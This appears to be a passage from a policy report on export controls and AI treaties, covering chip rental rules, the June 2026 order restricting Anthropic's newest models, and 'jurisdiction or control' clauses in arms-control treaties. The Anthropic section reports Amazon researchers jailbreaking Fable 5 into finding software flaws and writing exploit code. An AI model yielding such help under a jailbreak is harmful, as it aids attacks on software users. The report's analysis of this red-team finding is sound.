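Companies could get round the national limits by obtaining approval as trusted data centre operators. The kind of approval available depended on where a company had its headquarters. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* describes a "universal" approval for companies from the United States and certain allies, which would have let them build almost anywhere, and a "national" one for companies from elsewhere, which covered specified locations. Companies with universal approval had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in the United States and the 18 allied countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

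An American cloud provider with chips equal to a million H100s could therefore have placed at most 70,000 in Malaysia and 250,000 across all the countries of the middle group. One exemption covered only buyers both located and headquartered in allied countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS implements additional due diligence measures*. Neither a Malaysian company's data centre in Germany nor a German company's data centre in Malaysia would have qualified.

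SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* forecast that the rule would shift chips to big American cloud companies operating overseas more than it would reduce total sales. The European Commission protested because the rule put ten EU members in the top group and seventeen in the middle one. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, together with a control on exporting the weights of the most advanced models.

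### The rule of 19 November 2026

Until last month, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could usually rent one. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS took the view in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over the internet was not an export. Its May 2026 guidance on Chinese subsidiaries abroad did not change this. The guidance also did not require data centres that already had the chips to stop using them, according to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*.

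BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes most of this gap. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if they know it will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. BIS will judge applications case by case. "Knowledge" in American export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot avoid the rule by asking no questions. BIS expects suppliers and data centres to find out who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. They would have to check customers such as the Malaysian firm through which a Chinese company rented servers in 2025.

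A significant volume means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The multiplication makes speeds comparable, because chips handle short numbers faster than long ones. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, the same as the older H100's. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. It would take about 760 H200s or 330 B200s to reach the threshold.

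A cluster of 760 chips is small beside a frontier cluster but large beside the limits in MIRI's draft treaty. It would cost about $24 million at MIRI's 2025 price and have nearly fifty times the 16 H100s that a group could keep undeclared. Running at full speed, it would reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two weeks and repeat GPT-4's training run in about ten months. A Chinese company could stay just under the American threshold and still break MIRI's ban on large training runs.

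The deals that prompted the rule were well over the threshold. If the roughly 2,400 chips in Malaysia were H100s, they came to about three times the threshold, and the 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia came to about seven times. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200s, which is 45 times the threshold.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. A Chinese company that rented 500 H200s at each of three linked sites would therefore exceed the threshold. If it rented 500 from each of three unconnected providers, each rental would apparently stay below the threshold, which is why Heim and colleagues wanted providers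 to share information about their customers. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding sites together to be among the main subjects of industry comments.

The licence requirement also covers chips already in a data centre if the owner starts renting them to Chinese companies in large quantities. Data centres that were doing this before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat matters mainly to operators who want more American chips. Recommendation systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see next, are exempt. ByteDance could therefore presumably keep renting chips for TikTok's recommendations, but somebody would have to check that it did not also train models on them.

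The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers will pass chips on. The commerce secretary can add other countries. Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if monthly reports are filed, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

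The table applies both parts of the rule to a few invented cases.

| Who runs the data centre | Where | Use of the chips | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | Malaysia | American customers | No, with monthly reports |
| Malaysian company | Malaysia | Malaysian customers | Yes |
| American company | Malaysia | 1,000 H200s for a Chinese company | Yes |
| Norwegian company | Norway | 1,000 H200s for a Chinese company | Yes |
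| Norwegian company | Norway | 500 H200s for a Chinese company | No, unless linked sites bring the total above about 760 |

BIS also made it harder for companies in the restricted countries to have foreign factories make the AI chips they design. A factory such as TSMC must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is an AI chip that needs a licence. The rule leaves such designers fewer ways to show otherwise, and whether a designer can use those ways depends partly on where its ultimate parent company is based.

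BIS imposed these restrictions without first consulting the public, which the 2018 export control law allows, as Johnson (2026) noted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. It is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. That is unusual. Treasury Secretary Bessent also handles trade talks with Beijing, so the rule might become a concession in those talks, as the Affiliates Rule did.

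The rule's early effects seem large. The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm expects Chinese laboratories to do more of their training in China and to use foreign data centres for running finished models. That would make training harder for outsiders to inspect, because they would need Beijing's permission to enter a data centre in Inner Mongolia, whereas Malaysia can admit them to one in Johor.

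### China's controls on foreign-made goods

China has copied much of this approach. On 9 October 2025 its commerce ministry announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1 percent of the goods' value. Rare earths are metals used in magnets, lasers and chip-making machines, and China refines most of the world's supply. The ministry would also have required a licence for foreign goods made with Chinese rare earth technology, much like the American foreign direct product rule. It planned to review case by case any sale connected with the most advanced chips, or with AI that might have military uses.

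Under China's planned export controls, a Dutch company selling a chip-making machine to Taiwan might have needed permission from Beijing because of the magnets inside it. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called the plan a "global supply-chain power grab". The European Community had made the same complaint about the United States in 1982.

The controls on foreign-made goods were due to start in December 2025, but China suspended them for a year after Trump and Xi reached a trade deal. In November 2026 China extended the suspension by two months, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027 and also covers controls on industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026).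 The American suspension of the Affiliates Rule ends on the same day, so both sets of controls will take effect together unless the two governments extend the suspensions again.

An older Chinese measure, a notice of December 2024, banned most exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chip and weapons makers use, to the United States. It also made people in any country liable if they passed such Chinese goods on to Americans. China has suspended the ban until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) adds that a ban on supplying American military users remains in force.

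China also issued rules in 2021 that let it forbid companies to obey foreign laws it considers improper. A company that rents chips to Chinese customers in Singapore could therefore face an American order to stop and a Chinese order to ignore it, as Sensor's managers faced conflicting orders from Washington and The Hague.

### Whether host states have agreed

One could argue that an international agreement would only write down what these rules already do. American policy lets Malaysia host large data centres but requires Malaysian companies to ask Washington before owning the chips in them. It also stops Chinese companies from building large models in Malaysia without a licence, regardless of what the Malaysian government prefers. Malaysia never signed a promise to accept these limits and received no compensation for them.

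Defenders of the rules reply that host states accept the terms because they want the chips. Their best example is the UAE, which cut its AI ties with China in return for chips. The Diffusion Rule offered governments larger quotas in exchange for signing a security agreement. Malaysia also adopted a control of its own in July 2025, when it began requiring a permit to re-export American AI chips.

But Washington put Malaysia on the list of five countries sixteen months later. A government that meets the conditions and then faces stricter ones has agreed to little, and it has few alternatives to American chips. The November rule adds pressure on governments as well as companies. BIS will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may restrict imports from them or their access to chips. In practice, this requires Malaysia to police its data centres, a duty it never accepted in a treaty.

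So the UAE consented in a meaningful sense, and Malaysia, at most, put up with the rules. The rules also have a narrower effect than the argument suggests, because a state that cannot buy chips has not promised to forgo anything. It may train on Chinese chips, rent computing power just below the threshold, or send its researchers abroad. It has no duty to let anyone check, so other states get no assurance from it. It also has no claim to compensation and no say in when the restriction ends.

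American export rules also change too often to serve as one side of a lasting bargain. Washington abandoned the Diffusion Rule and suspended the Affiliates Rule within months of issuing them. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way for case-by-case sales to China of chips such as the H200, and ten months later BIS restricted renting the same chips abroad. A country that closed a frontier laboratory in exchange for chips would want the agreement to specify the supply and a penalty for withholding it.

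The United States can impose terms this way only while other countries need its chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* concludes that selling H200s to China does not seem to have slowed Beijing's effort to replace American chips with its own. If China succeeds and starts to export its chips, Malaysia would have another supplier, and an agreement that relied on American export law could not be enforced there.

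## The June 2026 order restricting Anthropic's models by citizenship

Export law applies to people as well as chips. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners anywhere, including its own foreign employees, from using its two newest models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls on a specific frontier model.

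### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went only to a small group of organisations that protect important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was available to everyone, but Anthropic set it to pass questions on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

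Researchers at Amazon, which Anthropic depended on for money and chips, soon produced the evidence against it. They found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes its main demand that Anthropic obtain a licence to send the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties for violations. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

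Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept running. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not force the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

Two weeks later Lutnick partly relented. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter of 26 June, which allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed restricted until 30 June, when Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

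*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three promises Anthropic had to make in return: to look for and deal with security risks, to report malicious activity to the US government, and to cooperate with it on protocols for these models and future ones. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls. The emergency restriction on foreigners thus gave Washington lasting influence over how an American company releases its models at home.

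### "Is informed" letters and deemed exports

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the export-control agency BIS sends to tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. Such a letter takes effect at once, and BIS does not have to publish it or consult anyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that BIS had often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but never with such broad effect.

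The letter relied on two provisions, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses and users in countries including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other is a section of the 2018 export control law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The first is an odd basis for cutting off civilians in countries such as Denmark, and the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

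The letter relied on the deemed export rule to cover foreigners inside the United States. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil counts as an export to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. For example, an engineer in Texas who shows controlled designs to an Indian colleague on a work visa has exported them to India.

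The rule did not follow citizenship exactly, because permanent residents, like American citizens, are not "foreign persons". The table applies the letter's wording to invented users, on the assumption that using a model counts as receiving an export.

| User | Where | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| American citizen | Ohio | No |
| French citizen with US permanent residency | San Francisco | No |
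| French citizen on a work visa | San Francisco | Yes, as a deemed export |
| American citizen | London | Yes, because the destination is foreign |
| British citizen | London | Yes |

Anthropic might have blocked most users abroad by their internet addresses, although anyone can disguise an address cheaply. This would not have identified a French visa holder in San Francisco. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that people do not give their nationality when they open an account, and that nothing in the order stopped an American from forwarding the model's answers to a foreigner.

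The order also divided Anthropic's workforce by citizenship. American researchers in San Francisco could lawfully keep working with Mythos 5, but their British colleagues on work visas and the staff in London and Zurich could not. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that such a control might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Anthropic's customers would have had the same difficulty with their own foreign staff, because many companies build Claude into internal tools that send it requests automatically.

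### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The order assumed that a company exports something when its model answers a foreigner's question. The law may not support that assumption. Rozenshtein considers whether the export could be the model's weights, its answers or access to the running model.

Sending a copy of the weights abroad would be the clearest case. But customers receive only the text that the model produces, so a control on the weights alone would have affected some of Anthropic's foreign staff and hardly anyone else.

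The models' answers are a more promising basis for the government's claim. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might qualify. But Lutnick's letter named the models and didn't mention particular answers or controlled items, so it stopped Fable 5 from helping a Canadian with a tax return as well as from helping a Russian spy.

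The Harvard Law Review essay argues that access to a model is not in itself a release, because the user never sees the weights, the source code or the design. BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

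The government could answer that people can extract much of a model's ability through its answers. In distillation, a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay replies that if sharing object code is not a controlled release just because someone could reverse engineer it, giving access to a model should not be one just because someone could distill it. Distillation may be the greater danger in practice, but the regulation covers the release of technology and does not mention copying an ability.

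The House of Representatives seems to have thought that the law had a gap, because in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. BIS's November rule on rented computing power did not settle whether the controls cover remote use of models, because its licence requirement applies to the chips.

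Rozenshtein nevertheless thought the legal authority for the June order "plausible", while the Harvard essay called it novel and uncertain. A court could have decided the matter after Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access* reports that the order had cut off the company's developers in Canada from Anthropic's models. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order, arguing among other things that it went beyond the 2018 law.

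Legion dropped the case after Lutnick lifted the controls, according to its law firm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge ruled on whether access is an export, so the government can make the same claim again, and the next company to face it will have no precedent to rely on.

### Arguments about the order

The administration presented the order as a last resort. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the government had told Anthropic about the jailbreak and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said officials then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the problem. An unnamed official told Politico that they had begged Anthropic for hours to work with them, according to IAPP, an association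 of privacy professionals.

The worry was that foreign intelligence services, such as China's and Russia's, could use the models for cyberattacks. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a further report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That report rested on a single source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter.

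Anthropic disputed the danger. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and all eight it tried, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code to exploit the one flaw. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops a larger number of harmless programming requests.

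Hoefer sees two theories of control behind this dispute. Under the first, the government should restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do, and Anthropic's tests are strong evidence against the order. Under the second, a dangerous ability justifies control even if other models have it too. The second is easier to apply, and Hoefer thinks it deserves more respect than critics give it, because a government cannot take an ability back once it has spread. But under this theory the government should have restricted the other models as well.

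Critics suspected that politics explained the difference. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order. Huamani (2026) reported in August that federal judge Rita Lin had ruled that the Pentagon acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. Her ruling concerned the Pentagon's label, and no court has found that Lutnick's order was retaliation. The government also asked OpenAI in June to limit its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners, which suggests that its concern went beyond one company.

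Even if the danger was serious, restricting access by nationality was a poor way to contain it, because an American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. Officials probably chose a rule about foreigners because export law, which works by borders and nationality, was the quickest tool they had. Anthropic itself favours a law that would let the government block unsafe models under clear standards and a fair process.

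### Britain and the European Union

Allied governments had no warning of the order and no influence over it. Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, lobbied the White House for an exemption over the weekend. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that a source had told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that officials expected any relaxation to apply globally, as eventually happened for Fable 5.

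Britain's cooperation on safety did not help it. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the government's AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release. In the debate, which Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces, one peer said that the institute had found ways round the safeguards before the launch and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have a legal power to delay dangerous models. Another defended Washington, saying it had used the legislation available to it and had cut off American companies too. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, argued that the national model it wants to build would cost millions of pounds rather than billions. The minister pointed to the existing plans for sovereign AI.

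The European Commission said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, wrote that Europe was "not a security risk". At the G7 summit on 17 June, French President Emmanuel Macron discussed with other leaders and AI executives how to provide the best models through "trusted partners" (Bloomberg Government, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models*, 2026).

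The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, described the suspension as a "kill switch" that had become real. It recalled that Adobe had suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 because of an American executive order. Cameron Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary when Edward Snowden revealed American internet surveillance in 2013, compared the June order with Barack Obama's response to the revelations. Obama had reassured Americans that one programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed everyone else. Kerry argues in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* (2026) that the order likewise treated allies as adversaries and would push them towards their own AI.

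Eighteen days was too short to test that prediction. European governments complained, but several joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, in the last week of June. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the Commission was still negotiating for access to Mythos after the controls ended.

### A similar order under an AI agreement

The order stopped people from using finished models, but Anthropic could still train new ones. An "is informed" letter would be a weak tool for preventing that, because American staff who train a model on chips in Texas and keep the weights there export nothing. Export law could at most have kept Anthropic's foreign researchers away from the work, so the United States would need a different law to keep a promise to end frontier training.

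An order like Lutnick's would be more useful for cutting off a laboratory abroad, such as the example company's in State B. It would also apply to B's citizens who worked at the headquarters in State A, unless they were permanent residents there.

A state that agreed not to develop frontier AI in return for access to foreign models would need the treaty to require notice before access is suspended and to allow suspension only for stated reasons.

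A British negotiator might ask for a copy of the weights run by a British operator, which would be safer still. That copy would have kept working on 12 June, because Lutnick's letter was addressed to Anthropic, which could not have switched off a computer it did not run. The US government could have sent the British operator a separate letter, but it would then have been giving orders to a foreign company, and British law might have required that company to refuse.

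## "Jurisdiction or control" clauses in arms-control treaties

An agreement to forgo frontier AI would need a clause specifying which people, companies and places each state must police. Most arms-control treaties since the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 have one, usually based on the phrase "jurisdiction or control".

A "jurisdiction or control" clause requires a government to stop private people and companies, as well as its own soldiers and officials, from doing what the treaty forbids. This duty also applies in places abroad that the government controls, such as a military base.

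In the 1980s the West German company Imhausen-Chemie helped Libya build a chemical weapons factory at Rabta, and hid this partly by pretending the plant was for a customer in Hong Kong. A German court imprisoned the head of the company in 1990 for breaking export and tax law. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which negotiators finished two years later, requires every member to make such help a crime.

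### How the wording changed

Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each member to "prohibit and prevent" the development and stockpiling of biological weapons within its territory, "under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere". The article does not mention companies or citizens, so if a French company developed a biological weapon in Brazil, lawyers could disagree about whether the work was under French jurisdiction.

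According to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention could not agree whether a state "controls" a chemical agent developed by a foreign company that the state only partly owns. They agreed much more easily on what it means to control a place. Each member is therefore responsible for the chemical weapons it owns or possesses, and for all those in any place under its jurisdiction or control, whoever owns them.

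The same disagreement would arise again if an AI treaty made states responsible for compute under their "control". The Emirati state fund MGX has invested in OpenAI's American data centres, and it would be unclear how large a stake would give the United Arab Emirates control of the chips.

The table compares whom each treaty requires a state to stop.

| Clause | On its own territory | In places it controls abroad | In other countries |
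|---|---|---|---|
| BWC, Article IV (1972) | Everyone | Everyone | Unclear |
| CWC, Article VII (1993) | Everyone, including companies | Everyone | Its citizens, but not its companies |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, Article III (1996) | Everyone, including companies | Everyone, including companies | Its citizens, but not its companies |
| Ottawa landmine treaty, Article 9 (1997) | Everyone | Everyone | "Persons" under its jurisdiction or control, which it does not define |

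The test-ban treaty is not yet in force, because some of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so.

### Article VII of the chemical convention

Article VII divides the duty into three parts.

- On its territory, and in any other place under its jurisdiction, a state must prohibit "natural and legal persons" from doing what the convention forbids to states. Natural persons are human beings, and legal persons are companies and other organisations. Their nationality makes no difference. The other places include ships and aircraft that the state has registered.
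- In places under its control but outside its jurisdiction, such as occupied territory, a state must "not permit" the forbidden activities.
- Everywhere else, a state must extend its penal law to natural persons who have its nationality.

The U.S. government explains that a state can prohibit something only by passing a law, and that negotiators took "penal" to include civil and administrative penalties. A heavy fine on a company would therefore count as penal.

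The test-ban treaty adds a duty to prevent. *Article III*, a commentary on the treaty published online by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), points out that a state must enforce its ban as well as enact it, but breaks the duty to prevent only if an explosion takes place. Under an AI treaty with the same wording, a state that outlawed large training runs but never inspected a data centre would meet its duty to prohibit, but would break its duty to prevent as soon as somebody completed a large run there.

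### Subsidiaries abroad

The third part of Article VII covers a state's citizens abroad but not its companies. If a citizen of State A goes to State C and makes nerve gas, A must treat this as a crime. If a company from A sets up a subsidiary in C and hires local people to make the gas, Article VII does not require A to apply its law to the subsidiary.

The negotiators did this deliberately. The U.S. government describes it as a compromise between supporters and opponents of extraterritorial law. One reason it gives is that a company's nationality is more open to dispute than a person's. The dispute over the Soviet pipeline had begun only ten years before the talks ended. Negotiators of the test-ban treaty copied the compromise.

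The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) also forbids members to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do prohibited work, and Article VII extends that ban to private persons. If a company's foreign subsidiary made nerve gas, the parent company's home state would therefore have to stop the parent from paying for the work or sending equipment from that state's territory. Frontier AI subsidiaries tend to need a lot of such support. A frontier AI treaty with the CWC's wording would require the United States to stop nearly all of DeepMind's frontier work in London, even if that work fell outside US jurisdiction or control, because it relies on Alphabet's support.

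The gap matters more for a subsidiary that can operate without its parent's help. If it has its own chips and customers, the parent may only hold the shares and collect dividends, which is hard to call assistance. A joint venture in which the company from A owns 40 percent and has little influence would be even further from A's reach.

### National laws

Some countries' laws cover more than Article VII requires. Britain's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* applies to acts anywhere by British nationals and by companies registered in the United Kingdom. The *Biological Weapons Act 1974* likewise covers acts abroad by any "United Kingdom person". Ministers can extend both laws to companies registered in the Channel Islands, and the Privy Council's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996 (Jersey) Order 1998* did so for Jersey.

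These laws use the incorporation test. An AI law written the same way would cover DeepMind Technologies if it trained a model in Finland, because the company is registered in Britain. It would not cover a Finnish subsidiary of a British company. It would cover a company registered in Jersey or the Cayman Islands only if ministers made a separate order.

Other governments have done only what the convention requires. A brief for Hong Kong's Legislative Council explained that the territory's chemical weapons bill covered acts abroad by Chinese nationals who were permanent residents of Hong Kong because the convention required it. The bill did not cover acts abroad by Hong Kong companies. American chemical weapons law punishes offences abroad by a "national of the United States", which means a person, not a company, because the term comes from immigration law. So the United States claims less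 authority over its companies' chemical weapons work abroad than over the sale of foreign-made AI chips.

International bodies have suggested ways to reach companies. The 2011 BWC Review Conference asked members to cover acts anywhere by "natural or legal persons possessing their nationality", but only if their constitutions allowed it. The 2022 conference could not agree on a text about the individual articles, according to CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023). The CTBTO, the test-ban treaty's organisation, recommends making companies and ultimately their directors liable in its *Guide to CTBT National Implementation Measures* (2025). Director liability would help State A if the subsidiary's directors were its citizens, but the parent company could easily appoint directors of other nationalities.

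The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the Chemical Weapons Convention, offers sample provisions for national laws in its *Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010). The kit's provision on acts outside a state's jurisdiction covers only natural persons, even in places under the state's control, although the convention makes no exception for companies there. A government that copied the provision could fail to cover a company working in territory its army occupied. However, the OPCW warns that the kit is an illustration and not a model law.

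### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Resolution 1540

The NPT has no clause that requires members to police private persons. It uses the words "jurisdiction" and "control" only to define which nuclear material the IAEA may inspect. The treaty did not require states to criminalize copying or selling centrifuge designs, so A. Q. Khan's copying of them did not put the Netherlands in breach.

The UN Security Council filled part of this gap in April 2004, two months after Khan confessed on Pakistani television to selling nuclear technology. Resolution 1540 requires all states to pass and enforce laws that prohibit "non-state actors" from making, acquiring, transporting or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also guard and account for the relevant materials, and control their export. CTBTO notes that the resolution binds every UN member. It therefore binds Pakistan, India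 and Israel, which never joined the NPT. Pakistan, then on the Council, voted for it.

A Security Council resolution on AI modelled on Resolution 1540 would bind even states that refused to sign a treaty. But Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as someone who is not acting under the lawful authority of any state, so a frontier company with a licence from a permitted state would not count. Such a resolution could be useful against criminals and rogue start-ups, but it would not restrict Google as long as the American government approved of its work. Any of the five permanent members could veto it, and the United States and China have the most to lose from a strict one.

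The BWC, the CWC, the test-ban treaty and the landmine treaty impose the same ban on all their members, so one member can police its citizens anywhere without interfering with work that another member is allowed to do. The NPT allows American and British laboratories to work on nuclear weapons, so a ban on Belgians or Canadians doing such work anywhere would have interfered with those laboratories. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has a clause on private persons, worded like the one in the landmine treaty, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. An AI agreement that permitted some states to develop frontier AI and restrained others would face the same problem as the NPT, so its drafters could not simply copy the CWC.

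### Places that a state controls without owning them

In Northern Cyprus, one state has jurisdiction and another has control. International law treats the whole island as the territory of the Republic of Cyprus, but Turkish troops have held the north since 1974. Cyprus and Turkey both belong to the landmine treaty, which gives members ten years to clear the mines in areas under their "jurisdiction or control".

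Cyprus's *Request for an extension of the deadline for completing the destruction* (2012) argues that the words "jurisdiction or control" bind both Cyprus as the sovereign and Turkey as the occupier. Cyprus had nearly finished clearing the minefields it could reach, but it had no access to the north and asked for three more years. It has since requested further extensions, including one to July 2028 because of "lack of effective control", according to Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2024* (2024). Turkey also disputes where the remaining mines are, and has called Cyprus's account "a blatant falsehood", according to Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025).

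Taiwan's status would be a much more serious problem in an AI agreement than in earlier arms-control treaties, because of TSMC's chip factories. China claims Taiwan as its territory but does not control it. If China signed an agreement that made states answer for chip factories under their "jurisdiction or control", it could insist that Taiwan's factories were its responsibility, but inspectors would still need Taiwan's permission to enter them. The IAEA has solved this in practice for nuclear sites by inspecting Taiwan's under an arrangement that includes the United States, although Taiwan is not a member of the agency.

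Control is also hard to define when troops are in a country by invitation. In January and May 2006, British soldiers in southern Iraq destroyed 21 old canisters of what they believed was sarin, a nerve agent, without declaring them to the OPCW. The United Kingdom voluntarily told the OPCW about the canisters in April 2009. When another member asked for an explanation, the United Kingdom (2010) replied that it had stopped being an occupying power in 2004, that its troops were there at the Iraqi government's invitation, and that the convention's rules on declaration did not fit a war zone.

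A comment under *Iraq's Abandoned CW's* (2014), a post on the legal blog Arms Control Law, takes the opposite view of the chemical weapons Americans found in Iraq, arguing that an occupying power has effective control of the territory and so must declare any chemical weapons there, and that war does not suspend the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The British answer works only if control requires occupation. But the U.S. government also counts foreign bases as places under a state's control, and treats a state as responsible for any chemical weapon it physically possesses. On that view, Britain was responsible for the first sixteen canisters, because its soldiers held them overnight. The declaration would have mattered because Iraq did not join the convention until 2009, so on the British reading no state had to report the weapons for three years.

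### "Jurisdiction" in draft AI treaties

If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of MIRI's draft, uses "jurisdiction" in three ways.

- Article I obliges members to prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions". Since borders come first, "jurisdictions" presumably covers something more, but the draft does not specify what.
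- Article IV obliges a member not to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the limit on training. This depends on who is training and not on where the chips are.
- Article V obliges members to put large groups of chips "within their jurisdiction" into declared facilities. This depends on where the chips are.

The draft defines sixteen terms, including "AI chips" and "training run", but not "jurisdiction" or "entity". Its drafters say they are not experts in international law and offer the text only as an illustration.

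Article IV would close the subsidiary gap if "entity" meant a whole group of companies. Alphabet is clearly within American jurisdiction, so the United States would have to stop it from training a large model in Finland. But Alphabet's group also has offices in London. If those offices put the whole group within British jurisdiction, Britain would break the treaty whenever Google trained a large model in Oklahoma, which Britain cannot prevent. If "entity" means a single registered company, Britain would be responsible only for British companies, and Google could train the model through a company registered elsewhere.

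None of these three articles uses the word "control", so a state could build a data centre on land it occupied but did not claim, and argue that the chips were outside its jurisdiction. The arms-control treaties add "control" to prevent such arguments.

### The example company under each formula

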